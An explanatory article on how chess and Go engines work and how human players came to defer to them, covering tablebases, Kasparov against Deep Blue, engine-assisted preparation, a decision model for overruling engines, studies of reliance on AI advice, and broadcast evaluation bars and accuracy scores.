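# Human deference to superhuman chess and Go engines

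## What chess and Go engines compute, and how far ahead they are

A chess or Go engine is a program that takes a position, recommends a move and gives a number for who stands better. Engines overtook the best human chess players around the turn of the century and the best Go players in 2016 and 2017. Stockfish, for years among the strongest chess engines, and KataGo, a favourite study tool of Go players, are both free and run on a home computer. Players of both games have therefore had access for years to engines that outplay them, and they regularly have to decide what to do when an engine's judgment differs from their own. Deference means accepting the engine's judgment over one's own in such a case, and overruling means going against it.

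Both games are for two players, with no dice and no hidden cards. Chess players try to trap the opposing king on a board of 64 squares. Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 lines by 19, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. The main dates in the machines' rise are these:

- **1997:** IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, in a match.
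- **2016:** AlphaGo, from the company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players of his generation.
- **2017:** DeepMind's AlphaZero started from the bare rules of chess, practised against itself and beat the Stockfish of the day with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses.
- **2019:** David Wu published KataGo.
- **2026:** The Stockfish project released version 19 in September.

### From a position to a move

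An engine searches, which means playing out possible continuations, and it evaluates, which means putting a number on the positions where the search stops.

Chess engines mostly search by the minimax rule. White tries to raise the evaluation and Black tries to lower it, so an engine values a move by the position it leads to if both sides then play their best moves. White has 20 legal moves at the start and usually more later, and the Stockfish developers' FAQ puts the practical limit of an exhaustive search at 8 or perhaps 10 half-moves (a half-move is one turn by one player), even at millions of positions a second. Engines therefore skip most of the branches. At a depth of 50 half-moves, Stockfish 15.1 followed about 1.5 moves per turn on average. That gives about 640 million positions (1.5 to the power of 50), whereas 30 moves per turn would give a number with 74 digits. Because of this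 selectivity, Stockfish sometimes overlooks a short forced checkmate that a cruder program would find.

The way engines score positions has changed more. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), the paper that introduced AlphaZero, describes how the 2016 version of Stockfish did it. Stockfish checked a long list of features that people had written down, such as the pieces on each side, their mobility, the pawn structure and the safety of the king, then multiplied each by a weight and added up the results. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), Go proved too subtle for any scientist to find rules of thumb that worked, so programs had to learn from game records or from playing themselves.

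AlphaZero brought the learned approach to chess. Its neural network takes a position and returns a probability for each possible move, along with an estimate of the result on a scale from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win). During training the program plays itself. After each batch of games, an adjustment moves the estimates closer to the actual results, and the move probabilities closer to the moves that the search ended up preferring. The search is also of a different kind, Monte Carlo tree search, which walks down the tree of continuations again and again. In the version that Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives for KataGo, each step of the walk takes the move *c* with the highest value of

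V(c) + 1.1 × P(c) × √(total visits) / (1 + N(c))

where V is the average value found below that move so far, P is the network's first guess at how good the move is, and N counts the earlier visits. The second term shrinks as visits pile up, so the search keeps returning to good moves but spends some effort on neglected ones. It is far more selective than brute calculation: Silver and Hubert's team measured 80 thousand positions a second for AlphaZero against 70 million for Stockfish.

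Stockfish still searches in the old style, but in 2020 it gained a small neural network for evaluation, and with Stockfish 16.1 the developers removed the hand-written rules altogether. The release note for Stockfish 19 mentions hundreds of billions of training positions, all scored by a network from Leela Chess Zero, a free engine modelled on AlphaZero. The change matters a good deal for deference, because a person could once read the weights in the hand-written rules to see why the program rated a position highly, while the network gives only a score. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, has said "We don't actually know" about how AlphaZero values a rook against a knight.

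### What the number means

Chess engines evaluate positions in pawns or hundredths of a pawn (centipawns), with positive numbers favoring White and negative numbers favoring Black. Wilkenfeld's 2019 essay *Can Chess Survive Artificial Intelligence?* gives +0.46 as a typical broadcast reading for a small White advantage and −2.00 for a decisive Black one.

An evaluation of +1.00 used to mean roughly an advantage worth one extra pawn. Neural evaluation weakened that link, and the scale began to drift. In June 2020, a score of 113 centipawns corresponded to a 50 percent chance of winning for Stockfish; by July 2022 it took 167, according to the change log in NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20221105-0815* (2022). Since November 2022, the developers have defined +1.00 as a 50 percent chance of winning when Stockfish plays itself with one minute per player plus 0.6 seconds a move.

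They refit the scale from time to time. A recalibration in NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026) would turn what had been 0.78 into roughly 1.00. With about three quarters of the material still on the board, the fitted curve is close to

chance that White wins = 1 / (1 + e^((1 − x)/0.2))

where x is the evaluation in pawns. At 0.00 each side wins fewer than one game in a hundred and 98.7 percent are draws. At +0.46 White wins about 6 percent of the time, at +1.00 half the time, and at +2.00 about 99 percent. So the "small advantage" on the broadcast screen is, between two engines of today, very nearly a draw.

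The curve may not hold for games between two people, because it comes from engines playing engines. The evaluation estimates what happens when both sides keep playing at engine level. The developers warn that a position with a negative evaluation can still be won against a weak opponent.

AlphaZero's single number has a different weakness because it is an expected score, which counts a draw as half a win. A score of one half could describe a dead draw or a wild position that either side might win. Every Leela network since July 2019 has therefore given separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, as Leela Chess Zero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020) explains.

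Go engines report a win rate, the chance that a player wins if both sides continue at engine strength. KataGo also reports a point lead, an estimate of the average final margin. Wu added score prediction to speed up training, because a win or loss alone gives the network very little information about which part of the board it misjudged. The point lead also suits human players, who count points when they judge a game. The Go teacher Nate Morse told Frank Lantz, in an interview for the games blog *Donkeyspace*, that the point count made KataGo immediately more useful for study than any earlier engine.

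In Go, the average score margin and the win rate can favour different players. In *Score mean versus probability*, a post on a Go forum, xela imagines a player who wins by 50 points if he can kill a large enemy group and loses by 2 if he can't. If the attack works one time in ten, his average margin is 0.1 × 50 − 0.9 × 2, or 3.2 points in his favour, but his win rate is only 10 percent.

### Where the verdict is proved

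Chess and Go involve no chance or hidden information, so every position has a true result under perfect play. For almost all positions, nobody knows that result. The exception is chess positions with few pieces, which computers have solved and stored in a tablebase, a database of the results for every position with up to a given number of pieces, including the kings.

The program builds the tables backwards from checkmate. It starts with all the checkmates, marks every position from which a player can reach one, then every position from which the other player cannot avoid those, and continues until it finds no new positions. Any position left unmarked is a draw. Complete tables currently stop at seven pieces, about 420 trillion positions. The first free set became available in 2018, when revoof announced it on the chess site Lichess in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*. In its February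 2026 post *Op1*, Lichess added only 1.3 percent of the eight-piece positions, but these include about half of the ones that come up in real games. Full eight-piece tables are not expected soon.

These tables settle arguments about endgames. In the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match between Anatoly Karpov and Kasparov, Black had only one move that held the draw, a bishop retreat to the corner. Analysts took about thirty years to establish that convincingly, and the new table confirms it instantly. The table also shows that Tigran Petrosian had a win against Viktor Korchnoi in a 1976 ending that the two players drew. When Stockfish finds a forced route into a winning tablebase position, it leaves its usual scale and shows a number close to 200, which does not represent an advantage in pawns.

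An engine's evaluation is an unproven estimate unless the position is in the endgame tables or the search has followed a forced checkmate to the end. The estimate is usually very good, but *Analysing KataGo* (2024) cites tests in which even Leela's strongest network, with a deep search, failed on some five-piece endings. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes ways to beat KataGo in positions that it misjudges.

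### How far ahead

The usual yardstick in chess is the Elo rating, which turns the gap between two players into a prediction. If one player's rating is *d* points above the other's, the expected score per game, with a draw as half a point, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Equal ratings give an expected score of 0.5, and a gap of 400 points gives the stronger player 0.91. In November 2026 Stockfish was rated about 3650 on the main list of CCRL, a group of volunteers who test engines against one another. TechSpot, citing nearly the same figure, puts Stockfish almost 800 points above the peak rating of Magnus Carlsen, the leading human player. For a gap of 800 points, the formula gives the stronger player 1/(1 + 0.01), or 0.99. At his peak, Carlsen could therefore expect about one point from a hundred games against Stockfish, for example from two draws and 98 losses.

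That sum is only an illustration, because the two ratings come from separate pools. Elo measures differences among opponents who play each other, and the engines on these lists play other engines. An engine's rating also depends on which engine pool it is measured in. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, rates Stockfish 18 at 4093 on one list and 3829 on another, with different sets of shuffled starting positions. Draws also compress rating differences. The Stockfish developers call 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws a convincing match victory, but under the Elo formula it is a lead of only about 60 points. They consider Stockfish's rating on the human scale almost impossible to measure now, because a person would have to play it long enough to get a handful of draws and wins.

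Chess engines stay ahead of top human players even when the human gets a head start. In 2014 Hikaru Nakamura, then fifth in the world, played two games against Stockfish 5, a weaker version than today's, in which the engine began a pawn down. He drew one and lost the other.

Head starts can be measured more finely in Go than in chess. Black has the advantage of moving first, so White receives compensation points, called komi, typically 7.5. When one player is clearly weaker, that player takes Black and places extra stones before White's first move, and the komi drops to half a point or so. Two handicap stones are equivalent to Black moving, White passing, and Black moving again before White plays. Morse counts this as one and a half passes, a full one for the skipped turn and half of one because Black moved first without giving White the usual komi. He puts the total at about 18 points. The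 conversion is rough (three half-passes at 7.5 points each would be 22.5), and it holds only for the opening.

Engines evaluate an 18-point lead as almost certain to win. *Standard Go Positions with AI Evaluations* lists opening positions in which a 13.8-point lead has a win rate of 96.4 percent and a 21.2-point lead has one of 98.6 percent. But Morse estimates that professionals lose about 90 percent of their online games against the engine FineArt, even when they start with two handicap stones. Both can be right, because the listed win rates assume that an engine is playing Black, while Morse's estimate is for human professionals, who have to hold the lead. The top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, however, won a two-stone match against KataGo by two games to one in July 2026.

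### Trusting, deferring, imitating

People often confuse trusting an engine, deferring to it and imitating it. Players trust an engine when they believe its evaluation is probably right. They defer to it when they go further and let that evaluation decide a question they had judged differently. They imitate it when they make the moves it would make, for whatever reason.

Trusting an engine and copying its moves often don't go together. A grandmaster may fully believe the engine's verdict that an opening line is slightly inferior, and play it anyway because the opponent hasn't studied it. A beginner who has formed no view of the position can copy the engine's move without deferring, because he has no judgment of his own to give up. The German grandmaster Jan Gustafsson calls uncritical reliance "hitting spacebar", after the key that plays the engine's top choice in analysis software. A player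 who prepares this way can look very strong as long as the opponent stays within the prepared lines, and can then lose without understanding why.

The distinction also limits what game records can prove. A common statistic is the match rate, the share of a player's moves that equal the engine's first choice. Because it measures only agreement, it counts a move memorised the night before the same as one worked out at the board, though perhaps only the player who memorised the move deferred to the engine.

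## How chess players stopped overruling their engines

As late as 1985, a strong player who disagreed with a chess computer could be fairly sure of being right. That year Kasparov played thirty-two computers at once in Hamburg and won every game. Kasparov (2010) recalls getting into trouble once, against a model that carried his name, and escaping by offering a sacrifice that the computer wrongly accepted. Twenty years later, players of his strength were checking their ideas against a program before trusting them.

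### Endgame tables against the textbooks

The change began in the endgame, where computers played perfectly long before they played the rest of chess well. Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Labs, argued with the chess master David Levy over whether anyone could solve an ending completely by computer. He settled the argument by solving queen against rook. That ending has four pieces, including the kings, and 1.9 million legal positions, which a mainframe solved in half a day. The side with the queen wins in about nine positions out of ten, and with best play needs at most 31 moves.

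Chess writers had known since the 18th century that the queen wins, but they had thought the win was easier than it is. In *How God plays chess*, Friedel (2018) describes how he and Thompson challenged top players at a tournament in New Jersey to win against the table. The players would say it was quite easy and then fail again and again.

The best-known victim was Walter Browne, a several-time US champion. He played the side with the queen in one of the two positions that need the full 31 moves. Under chess's fifty-move rule, a player can claim a draw once both sides have made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. After 45 moves, Browne realised that he wouldn't win in time. He studied the ending and, later the same month, won from a different starting position, capturing the rook on the fiftieth move. *(Game-)tree searcher search* dates the demonstration to 1977, while other accounts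 give 1978.

Karpov and Kasparov also failed to win the ending, in a hurried attempt together when Friedel sat them down at a home computer in a press room in Brussels. Peter Leko, later one of the world's leading grandmasters, failed too when he stayed at Friedel's house at age 14. He then worked out the method in his head, in bed in the dark, and played it flawlessly at breakfast. Browne and Leko both learned to win the ending themselves, which went further than accepting that the table was right.

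Computer analysis overturned the accepted verdict on two bishops against a knight. In 1851 Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz published a position near the corner of the board in which they claimed the side with the knight could not lose. Every authority agreed with them for more than a century. In 1972 John Roycroft, who edited the endgame magazine *EG*, found that the bishops could drive the defender out of that corner, but he could not determine whether the defender could set up again in another one. When Thompson wrote to ask which five-piece ending he should examine, Roycroft suggested this one.

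EG's *A Prophecy Fulfilled* (1983) reports that the Kling and Horwitz position is a win for the bishops, as is the whole ending apart from some exceptional short draws. The win can take 66 moves, in which Roycroft distinguished five phases. The bishops' side first frees its pieces, the defender retreats to the corner previously considered safe, and the attacker forces him out again, much as Roycroft had found in 1972. Then come about 23 moves that appeared in no book, which Roycroft described as marked at times by "excruciating slowness and mystery", before the attacker wins the knight at the edge of the board.

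Roycroft set a good example of how to defer to a machine by inspecting its work first. "Computers working in relatively unexplored territory should not be trusted blindly", he wrote, and then added that he found the demonstration convincing. He had asked Thompson for an annotated printout that listed, at each turn, every move leading to a win of the same length, and had read through ten such listings to see which moves were forced and which were a matter of taste. The table itself was also close to a proof, because it was built backwards from the end by a method that doesn't rely on judgment.

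The long wins conflicted with the fifty-move rule. FIDE, the international chess federation, had allowed various exceptions since 1928 because analysts knew of a few endings that take longer. In 1984 it set a limit of 100 moves for three types of ending. Thompson's computer kept finding new cases, and in 1989 FIDE changed the limit to 75 moves and the list to six endings, now including two bishops against a knight. Researchers then found even longer wins in positions that rarely occur, many of them involving moves that nobody could understand. In 1992 FIDE dropped the exceptions and restored the fifty-move limit for all endings. By 2008 the record was 517 moves before the winning side could force a capture or a simpler ending.

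Chess officials accepted endgame tablebases as correct but declined to let them decide over-the-board tournament games, where a win that takes too long counts as a draw. Correspondence players, who send each other moves over months, may claim the tablebase result however many moves it would take.

### Kasparov against Deep Blue

Outside the endgame there were no proofs of the best move, and through the mid-1990s the best players still had good reason to trust their own judgment over an engine's. Kasparov lost the first game of his first match with Deep Blue, in February 1996, but won the match 4–2. In the last game he slowly improved his position while the machine, which had no plan, ended up with its pieces crammed into a corner and nothing useful to do.

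In the second game of the May 1997 rematch, Deep Blue could have won two pawns by sending its queen into Kasparov's position. A program of that period would normally have taken them. Deep Blue instead made a quiet bishop move that shut down any chance of counterplay. Kasparov wrote after the match that the machine was "showing a very human sense of danger" (quoted in Auerbach, 2014, *Why the Chess Computer Deep Blue Played Like a Human*).

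Kasparov, one of the strongest players in history, resigned after Deep Blue's 45th move as White. By the next morning his friends had found that he could have drawn. Black moves the queen deep into White's position and gives up a bishop, after which White's king cannot escape an endless series of checks. The draw was possible only because Deep Blue had moved its king to the wrong square one move earlier.

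Kasparov's resignation may have been the first great act of deference to an engine, but he saw no evaluation from Deep Blue during play. If he resigned because he assumed that such a strong opponent wouldn't have left him a draw, he was deferring to a verdict he had only imagined. He also accused IBM of having a grandmaster behind one of the moves, so the opponent he imagined may not have been a machine. And the position looked dreadful, which could have led him to resign against any opponent.

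A popular story traces the resignation to a bug in the first game, played the day before. Kasparov was winning that game when Deep Blue, on its 44th move, made a rook move that lost at once. In the version broadcast on The Engines of Our Ingenuity, a University of Houston radio series, Kasparov spent the evening puzzling over the move. With the help of his own chess computer, he concluded that Deep Blue was trying to lure him into a long line of play that he would end up losing, and he took the apparent blunder as a sign that the machine calculated very far ahead. Nate Silver argued in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) that this false impression unsettled Kasparov for the rest of the match.

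Deep Blue almost certainly had a bug, since two of its makers say so, but accounts differ on what it did. In an interview carried by UALR Public Radio (2014), Murray Campbell described Deep Blue calculating a move that would prolong the game, then switching at the last second to a completely different one. In Finley's retelling of Silver, the machine couldn't select a move and picked one at random. In *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*, the forum contributor BB+ quotes Feng-hsiung Hsu, Deep Blue's principal designer, who wrote in his memoir that the same bug had already made a smaller version of the machine lose a pawn in a training game.

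The bug's effect on Kasparov is much less certain. Silver's account requires that the odd rook move gave Kasparov an inflated opinion of the machine, and that this opinion led to the resignation. But Kasparov later wrote about a machine that refused a short-term advantage, which fits the quiet bishop move in game 2, not the rook move in game 1. Some retellings confuse the two moves. Finley links the bug to a remark by the grandmaster Yasser Seirawan about an "incredibly refined" move made "while ahead", but Deep Blue was losing when the bug occurred. The second game is enough to explain why Kasparov was shaken, and the bug may or may not have contributed.

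Deep Blue won the match 3½–2½. Players did not all start deferring to engines right away, partly because IBM shut the project down and partly because the programs people could buy were still beatable. In October 2002, Vladimir Kramnik, who had succeeded Kasparov as world champion, drew an eight-game match 4–4 with the commercial program Deep Fritz in Bahrain. He won two games by playing for slow advantages that the program's search couldn't detect. But in the sixth game he sacrificed a piece for an attack, and resigned after the program defended very accurately. Later analysis suggested that he too could have drawn. Kasparov tied two matches of his own against programs in 2003. By 2010, he wrote, a $50 program would crush most grandmasters.

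### Engines enter the opening

Players changed their habits while preparing openings at home, rather than in publicized matches like these. A grandmaster works out the first fifteen moves or more before a game, including answers to whatever the opponent is likely to try. Before computers, players prepared with books, published games and their own analysis.

Chess players prepared with databases before they prepared with engines. Wilkenfeld recounts how Kasparov used an early version of ChessBase, a program for looking up past games, to prepare for a simultaneous match against eight German opponents in 1987. After two days of study he won 7–1. But a database only contains what people have played. Kasparov found the engines of the early 1990s of little use for training, because their chess was "ugly and inhuman" even when it was dangerous. As the engines improved, he went back and tested his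 own opening repertoire against them.

Judit Polgár, who became a grandmaster at 15 and reached eighth place in the world in 2005, grew up preparing on paper. She told Wilkenfeld that by the early 2000s it was already very clear that players who didn't consult an engine would fall behind. She didn't enjoy working with one, because her strength was inventing ideas and computer analysis often showed that her creative ideas weren't good.

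Her testimony shows how the pressure worked. If a player trusts her own judgment of a risky opening line and nobody checks it with an engine, she risks little, because her opponent has to find the refutation at the board with the clock running. Once opponents have engines, one of them will find the refutation at home and memorise it. She then has a few minutes to answer moves prepared with an engine. The more rivals have engines, the greater the disadvantage of going without one, so a few early users can push everybody else into using them, including people who would much rather work alone.

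Checking the engine was also quick and easy. A player who thinks it is wrong can enter his own move and see the reply, which usually exposes a problem. After a few thousand such checks, most people stop disputing the engine's choices. Speelman (2025), in *Hand versus chip*, gives an example from a game between Wesley So and the world champion, Gukesh Dommaraju. Speelman, a grandmaster and former British champion, saw what seemed to him an extremely natural way for Black to shut a bishop out of play. The engine almost immediately found a brilliant reply that gave White a significant advantage.

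By testing moves on a computer, players also found that some that broke the old rules of thumb were playable. Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, one of the top French players, told Wilkenfeld that he now considers even far-fetched ideas. Kasparov saw the same thing in the younger generation, for whom a move is "simply good if it works and bad if it doesn't."

Still, players who defer to engines at home have to think for themselves in tournament games, where they can't consult one. Speelman, like Gustafsson in his remark about hitting spacebar, warns that players must direct their engines "rather than be swept along." Vachier-Lagrave worries that a player used to reading computer lines will find that his brain "will not switch on" during a game. When Speelman watches games online, he runs the engine for a second or so to get an evaluation, which he accepts, then turns it off and tries to work out the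 reasons himself.

### When overruling pays

Chess players stopped overruling their engines mostly because the engine had become more likely to be right when they disagreed, rather than because they were lazy or timid.

Take only the positions where a person and an engine disagree. Let *p* be the share of those disagreements in which the person is right. Let *g* be the average gain from overruling the engine when the person is right, and *l* the average loss when the person is wrong, both in game points. Following the engine every time is the baseline and counts as zero. Each act of overruling then changes the expected score by p·g − (1 − p)·l, so it pays only if

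p·g > (1 − p)·l

which is the same as p > l / (g + l).

In an invented example, a player disagrees with her engine 100 times and is right 3 times. She gains 0.3 points on average when she is right and loses 0.1 when she is wrong. If she overrules the engine all 100 times, she gains 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 points and loses 97 × 0.1 = 9.7, for a net loss of 8.8 points, the value of almost nine wins. This happens even though each correct decision gains three times as much as a wrong one loses. With these stakes, she would need to be right in a quarter of the disagreements to break even.

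Overruling the engine every time would have worked well for her with a weaker engine. If she were right in half of the disagreements, she would gain 50 × 0.3 − 50 × 0.1 = 10 points. Even if her own judgment stays the same, the policy starts to lose points once the engine improves enough to push *p* below the threshold. This is roughly what happened to grandmasters between Hamburg in 1985 and the mid-2000s.

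The value *p* covers only positions where the player and the engine disagree, which leaves out the easy ones where both are right, so it doesn't measure general skill. A grandmaster may choose the same move as the engine most of the time and still be wrong in nearly all the remaining cases. Feeling sure helps only if she tends to feel surer in the disagreements where she is right.

A person can still gain by overruling the engine under that last condition. Suppose the 3 cases in the example all fall among 5 positions of a kind she can recognise, such as fortresses, where a defender holds out behind a barrier although an engine's evaluation shows a large advantage for the other side. If she overrules the engine in those 5 and follows it in the other 95, she gains 3 × 0.3 and loses 2 × 0.1, for a net of +0.7. Her overall *p* is still 3 percent, but within the group it is 60 percent. She doesn't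 have to be very precise, since she would still break even if the group grew to 12 positions and overruling the engine was a mistake in 9 of them.

For a strong player, where she disagrees with the engine therefore matters more than how often. The gain is still small, 0.7 points over 100 disagreements in the example, and she gets it only if she knows in advance which positions belong to the group. She also needs a way to learn that she was right. If the engine is the only judge, every disagreement counts as her mistake, and her measured *p* is zero however good she is. Thompson's tables, a deeper search or the result of an actual game can show when she was right, but the tables don't help with most middlegame positions, and evidence from games accumulates slowly.

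The values of *g* and *l* also depend on who is playing. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020) considers an adviser that knows the true value of every chess position. This adviser gives the same value to the many positions that are theoretical draws, though a person finds some of them easy to play and others very hard. Even a perfect adviser could therefore recommend a move that loses points for the person it advises. Kasparov benefited from the same dependence on the player in Hamburg, where his unsound sacrifice happened to work against that particular opponent.

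### What people do with advice

A player can make a mistake by following bad advice, which researchers call over-reliance, or by rejecting good advice, which they call under-reliance. Researchers can't cleanly separate the two using game records, but they can in experiments, where they control when the advice appears and how often it is wrong.

*AI Knows Best?* (2025) is a recent example from teaching. Experienced tutors and online recruits with no tutoring experience made tutoring decisions with help from an AI that was right 80 percent of the time. In most conditions, the people with AI help scored below 80 percent, so they would have done better to accept every suggestion. The novices followed the AI more and so got more decisions right overall, but they also accepted more of its mistakes. The experienced tutors rejected more of the bad suggestions, but also too many of the good ones.

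A team can do worse than its own AI only if overruling the AI spoils more answers than it fixes. The experts had knowledge that the novices lacked, and it showed when the AI was wrong, but they couldn't distinguish those cases well enough from the ones where it was right. Written explanations from the AI did not solve this, because they made people more willing to accept its advice whether it was right or wrong.

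Players don't defer to AI as readily in every game. *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (2024) tested an AI adviser for Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayal, and found that players were rather conservative about its suggestions. Even novices did not follow them blindly. This is not very surprising, because a good move in Diplomacy depends on what other people intend, and even a newcomer can reasonably form their own opinion about that. The adviser also lacked the decades of famous victories that chess engines have.

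It is uncertain how far either result applies to chess. Stockfish is right in far more than four out of five disagreements with its users, so stubbornness should hurt an expert's results much more than it hurt the tutors'. But chess players can test a disagreement on the screen and get an answer within seconds, while tutors rarely get one at all. Years of that feedback probably explain why grandmasters were among the first to defer to engines, even though the tutoring result suggests they should be the most stubborn users. In ordinary play, the greater danger is probably too little deference among players who haven't had that feedback. Too much deference becomes harmful in the few kinds of position where engines fail, and novices can't judge the engine's evaluation for themselves in those positions.

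In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), grandmasters each worked through 36 to 48 chess puzzles alone and then saw AlphaZero's preferred line for each one. The researchers wanted to know whether the grandmasters could learn AlphaZero's ideas and apply them, so they did not measure how often anyone would have rejected its advice. The scoring could not have shown this either, because it counted AlphaZero's move as the solution to each puzzle and any other move as wrong.

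## Evaluation bars, accuracy scores and engine verdicts as ground truth

Researchers who score grandmasters by AlphaZero's moves use the engine as ground truth, a standard they assume is correct and use to judge other answers. Chess websites and broadcasters now do this constantly, for an audience that mostly could not have found the engine's move. The practice works well in most positions, but it also means that when a player and an engine disagree in public, people usually assume the player is wrong before they look at the position.

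### The bar beside the board

An evaluation bar is an on-screen strip beside the board, part white and part black. The white part grows as the engine's evaluation shifts in White's favour, and the bar updates within seconds of each move. On Lichess the bar shows estimated winning chances instead of the evaluation in pawns, so it moves a lot when one side gains an edge in a level game and very little when a winning position improves further. Broadcasts often show the numerical evaluation as well.

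The players don't see the evaluation bar. *Why Computers Didn't Ruin Chess (And Why They Might Yet)*, a blog post on Chess.com, compares the effect to Greek tragedy. A grandmaster thinks for twenty minutes, makes a move and looks pleased, but the audience has seen the bar jump and knows something has gone wrong.

Before broadcasts had an evaluation bar, commentators told viewers who was better. Say Chess' *The Great Eval Bar Debate* recalls the coverage of the 2018 Candidates, the tournament that picks the challenger for the world title. On the site Chess24, the grandmasters Peter Svidler and Jan Gustafsson talked through the games at roughly the slow pace of play. Chess.com later merged with Chess24, and most viewers moved to its faster coverage, where the announcers build excitement from swings in the bar, facial expressions and statistics. Say Chess suspects that people who complain about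 the bar actually miss the older commentary. That seems right, since commentators can still analyse slowly with a bar on screen. But the bar does change their job from judging who is better to explaining a number that viewers can already see.

The bar changed the spectators more. Edmonds (2018), in *Escaping checkmate*, described average players who check their phones during a live game and then type "What a blunder by Caruana!" about a man who was about to play for the world championship. A spectator can write that after reading a number, without finding the better move or understanding it once the engine shows it. Hardly anyone would find some of the missed moves. Danny King, a grandmaster and commentator, calls certain engine suggestions "machine moves" because they look wrong by every rule of thumb and may pay off only 25 moves later. The bar can drop just as far when a grandmaster misses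 one of those as when he leaves a piece where the opponent can take it.

Chess Engine Lab's *Comparing Different Ways to Calculate Accuracy* points out that the evaluation can fall even after the best move, because each new move lets the engine search a little further into the game. A viewer who sees the bar drop can't tell whether the player made a mistake or the search has only just reached a problem that was already there.

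Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's makers, told Edmonds that an engine makes chess better to watch because it lets him see who is really winning and anticipate mistakes. He also enjoyed the moments when the players understood a position better than the computer. But most viewers are not strong enough to recognise these moments until the evaluation bar moves in the player's favour.

Other viewers would rather watch without an engine's verdict. A Chess.com post, *the case against using computer chess engines during games on stream*, complains that a verdict without an explanation kills the suspense and makes the commentary feel pointless. Its author also found that he stopped developing ideas of his own. *The evaluation bar in the Speed Chess Championship streams* gives an example from a game between Hikaru Nakamura and Ding Liren, in which Ding made a daring capture with his knight and the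 bar hardly moved. Without the bar, the viewer who wrote the post would have admired the attempt and tried to work out the idea behind it. One reply to *The Great Eval Bar Debate* welcomes commentary both with and without an engine, since it is good to hear commentators work things out for themselves and also good to know when someone has missed a win.

Chess.com lets viewers of live events hide the evaluation bar. In *Turn off evaluation bar on live events*, belinox asked how to remove it, and another user pointed to two switches in the live window, one for the evaluation and one for the engine's lines. Viewers who turn both off still hear commentators who may be looking at the evaluation and the lines.

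Go broadcasts can carry a similar bar showing each player's win rate, which doesn't account for the margin of victory. Late in a close game, a one-point mistake can therefore send the bar from one end to the other, while a ten-point mistake in a lopsided game may not move it. A display of KataGo's point lead would show the size of both mistakes correctly, but it wouldn't show which one mattered to the result.

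Chess organisers are adding more numbers to their broadcasts. According to ChessBase's *World-сlass commentary meets cutting-edge technology at Salesforce FIDE World Championship Match* (2026), the official broadcast of the 2026 title match in Geneva has winning-chance estimates, a move predictor and evaluation tracking. Svidler is one of its commentators.

### From centipawns to a grade

After a game, the websites turn the engine's evaluations into a grade called accuracy. Lichess publishes its formulas. The first converts an evaluation into a winning chance:

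Win% = 50 + 50 × (2 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208 × c)) − 1)

where c is the evaluation in centipawns from the player's side. The second converts the winning chance that a move gave away into a score for that move:

Accuracy% = 103.1668 × e^(−0.04354 × (Win% before − Win% after)) − 3.1669

Suppose a player stands slightly better, at +0.50, and makes a move that lowers the evaluation to −1.00. The first formula gives 54.6 percent before the move and 40.9 percent after it, a loss of 13.7 percentage points. The second formula converts that loss into an accuracy of about 54 percent for the move.

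If the same player had dropped from +6.00 to +4.50, the loss in pawns would be the same, but the winning chance would fall only from 90.1 to 84.0 percent and the move would score about 76. Lichess converts evaluations to winning chances because a drop of three pawns is a major blunder in a level game but hardly matters in one that is already won.

The formula depends on whose winning chances it describes. Lichess fitted the curve to games between players rated about 2300 on its site. At +2.00, the curve gives 67.6 percent, counting a draw as half a win. Between two copies of Stockfish, the side with +2.00 wins about 99 percent of the time. Both figures can be right for their own players, but neither describes a world championship game, whose players are much stronger than the Lichess group and much weaker than Stockfish.

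Lichess calculates a game's accuracy by averaging two figures. The first is a weighted average of the move scores. Lichess divides the game into short overlapping stretches and gives more weight to moves in stretches where the winning chances varied more. The second is a harmonic mean, which low scores pull down sharply (for two moves scoring 100 and 50 it is 67, where the ordinary average is 75). Lichess says it tuned the method to match what players expect accuracy to feel like.

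Nobody can score above the engine on this scale. In Lichess's words, "from a chess engine standpoint, good moves don't exist!" A position's evaluation already accounts for any strong move available, so the player can only keep the advantage or lose some of it. This is true if the evaluations are perfect, but when the engine searches to a limited depth, a player who correctly overrules it may lose accuracy for doing so.

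### What accuracy leaves out

Lichess warns that Stockfish can judge whether a move was sound but can't measure how hard it was for a person to find. A forced recapture gets full marks, and so does the only saving move found after half an hour's thought. Stronger players can even lose accuracy because they tend to put their opponents under more pressure and create complicated positions in which both sides make mistakes. An opponent's early blunder raises the winner's score, because almost any sensible move then keeps the win. Lichess gives this as a reason not to treat an opponent's 96 percent accuracy as proof of cheating.

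Long, quiet endings also inflate accuracy scores. Matthias Blübaum and Javokhir Sindarov drew a game at the 2026 Candidates after a long, level ending. When Chess Engine Lab recalculated the scores without the moves from 33 onwards, White's accuracy on the Lichess formula fell from 95.5 to 92.8, and Black's from 94.3 to 90.6.

Chess Engine Lab also tried a different scale, on which a score of 80 means that the player lost less per move than in 80 percent of slow games between players rated above 2500. This scale is easy to interpret, but it made the problem with endings far worse. Without the ending, White's score in the same game dropped from 69.7 to 21.7. Discarding level endings wouldn't be fair either, because many positions that the engine scores at 0.00 are very hard to hold. To handle them properly, an accuracy score would need to account for how difficult a position is for people,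 which an engine evaluation doesn't measure.

### A weaker engine judges the champions

In 2006 Guid and Bratko, two computer scientists in Ljubljana, used the free engine Crafty to judge fourteen world chess champions, even though some of them were probably stronger than Crafty. Their paper *Computer Analysis of Chess Champions* covers 1,397 games, with over 37,000 positions, from world championship matches since 1886. Crafty searched 12 half-moves deep, or 13 in the endgame. For each champion, Guid and Bratko computed the average difference, in pawns, between Crafty's evaluations of its own best move and of the move he played.

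They started at move 12 so that later champions would not gain from a century of progress in the openings. They also dropped positions where both moves were worth more than two pawns to either side, because winning players often choose a safe move over the best one, and losing players may set a trap.
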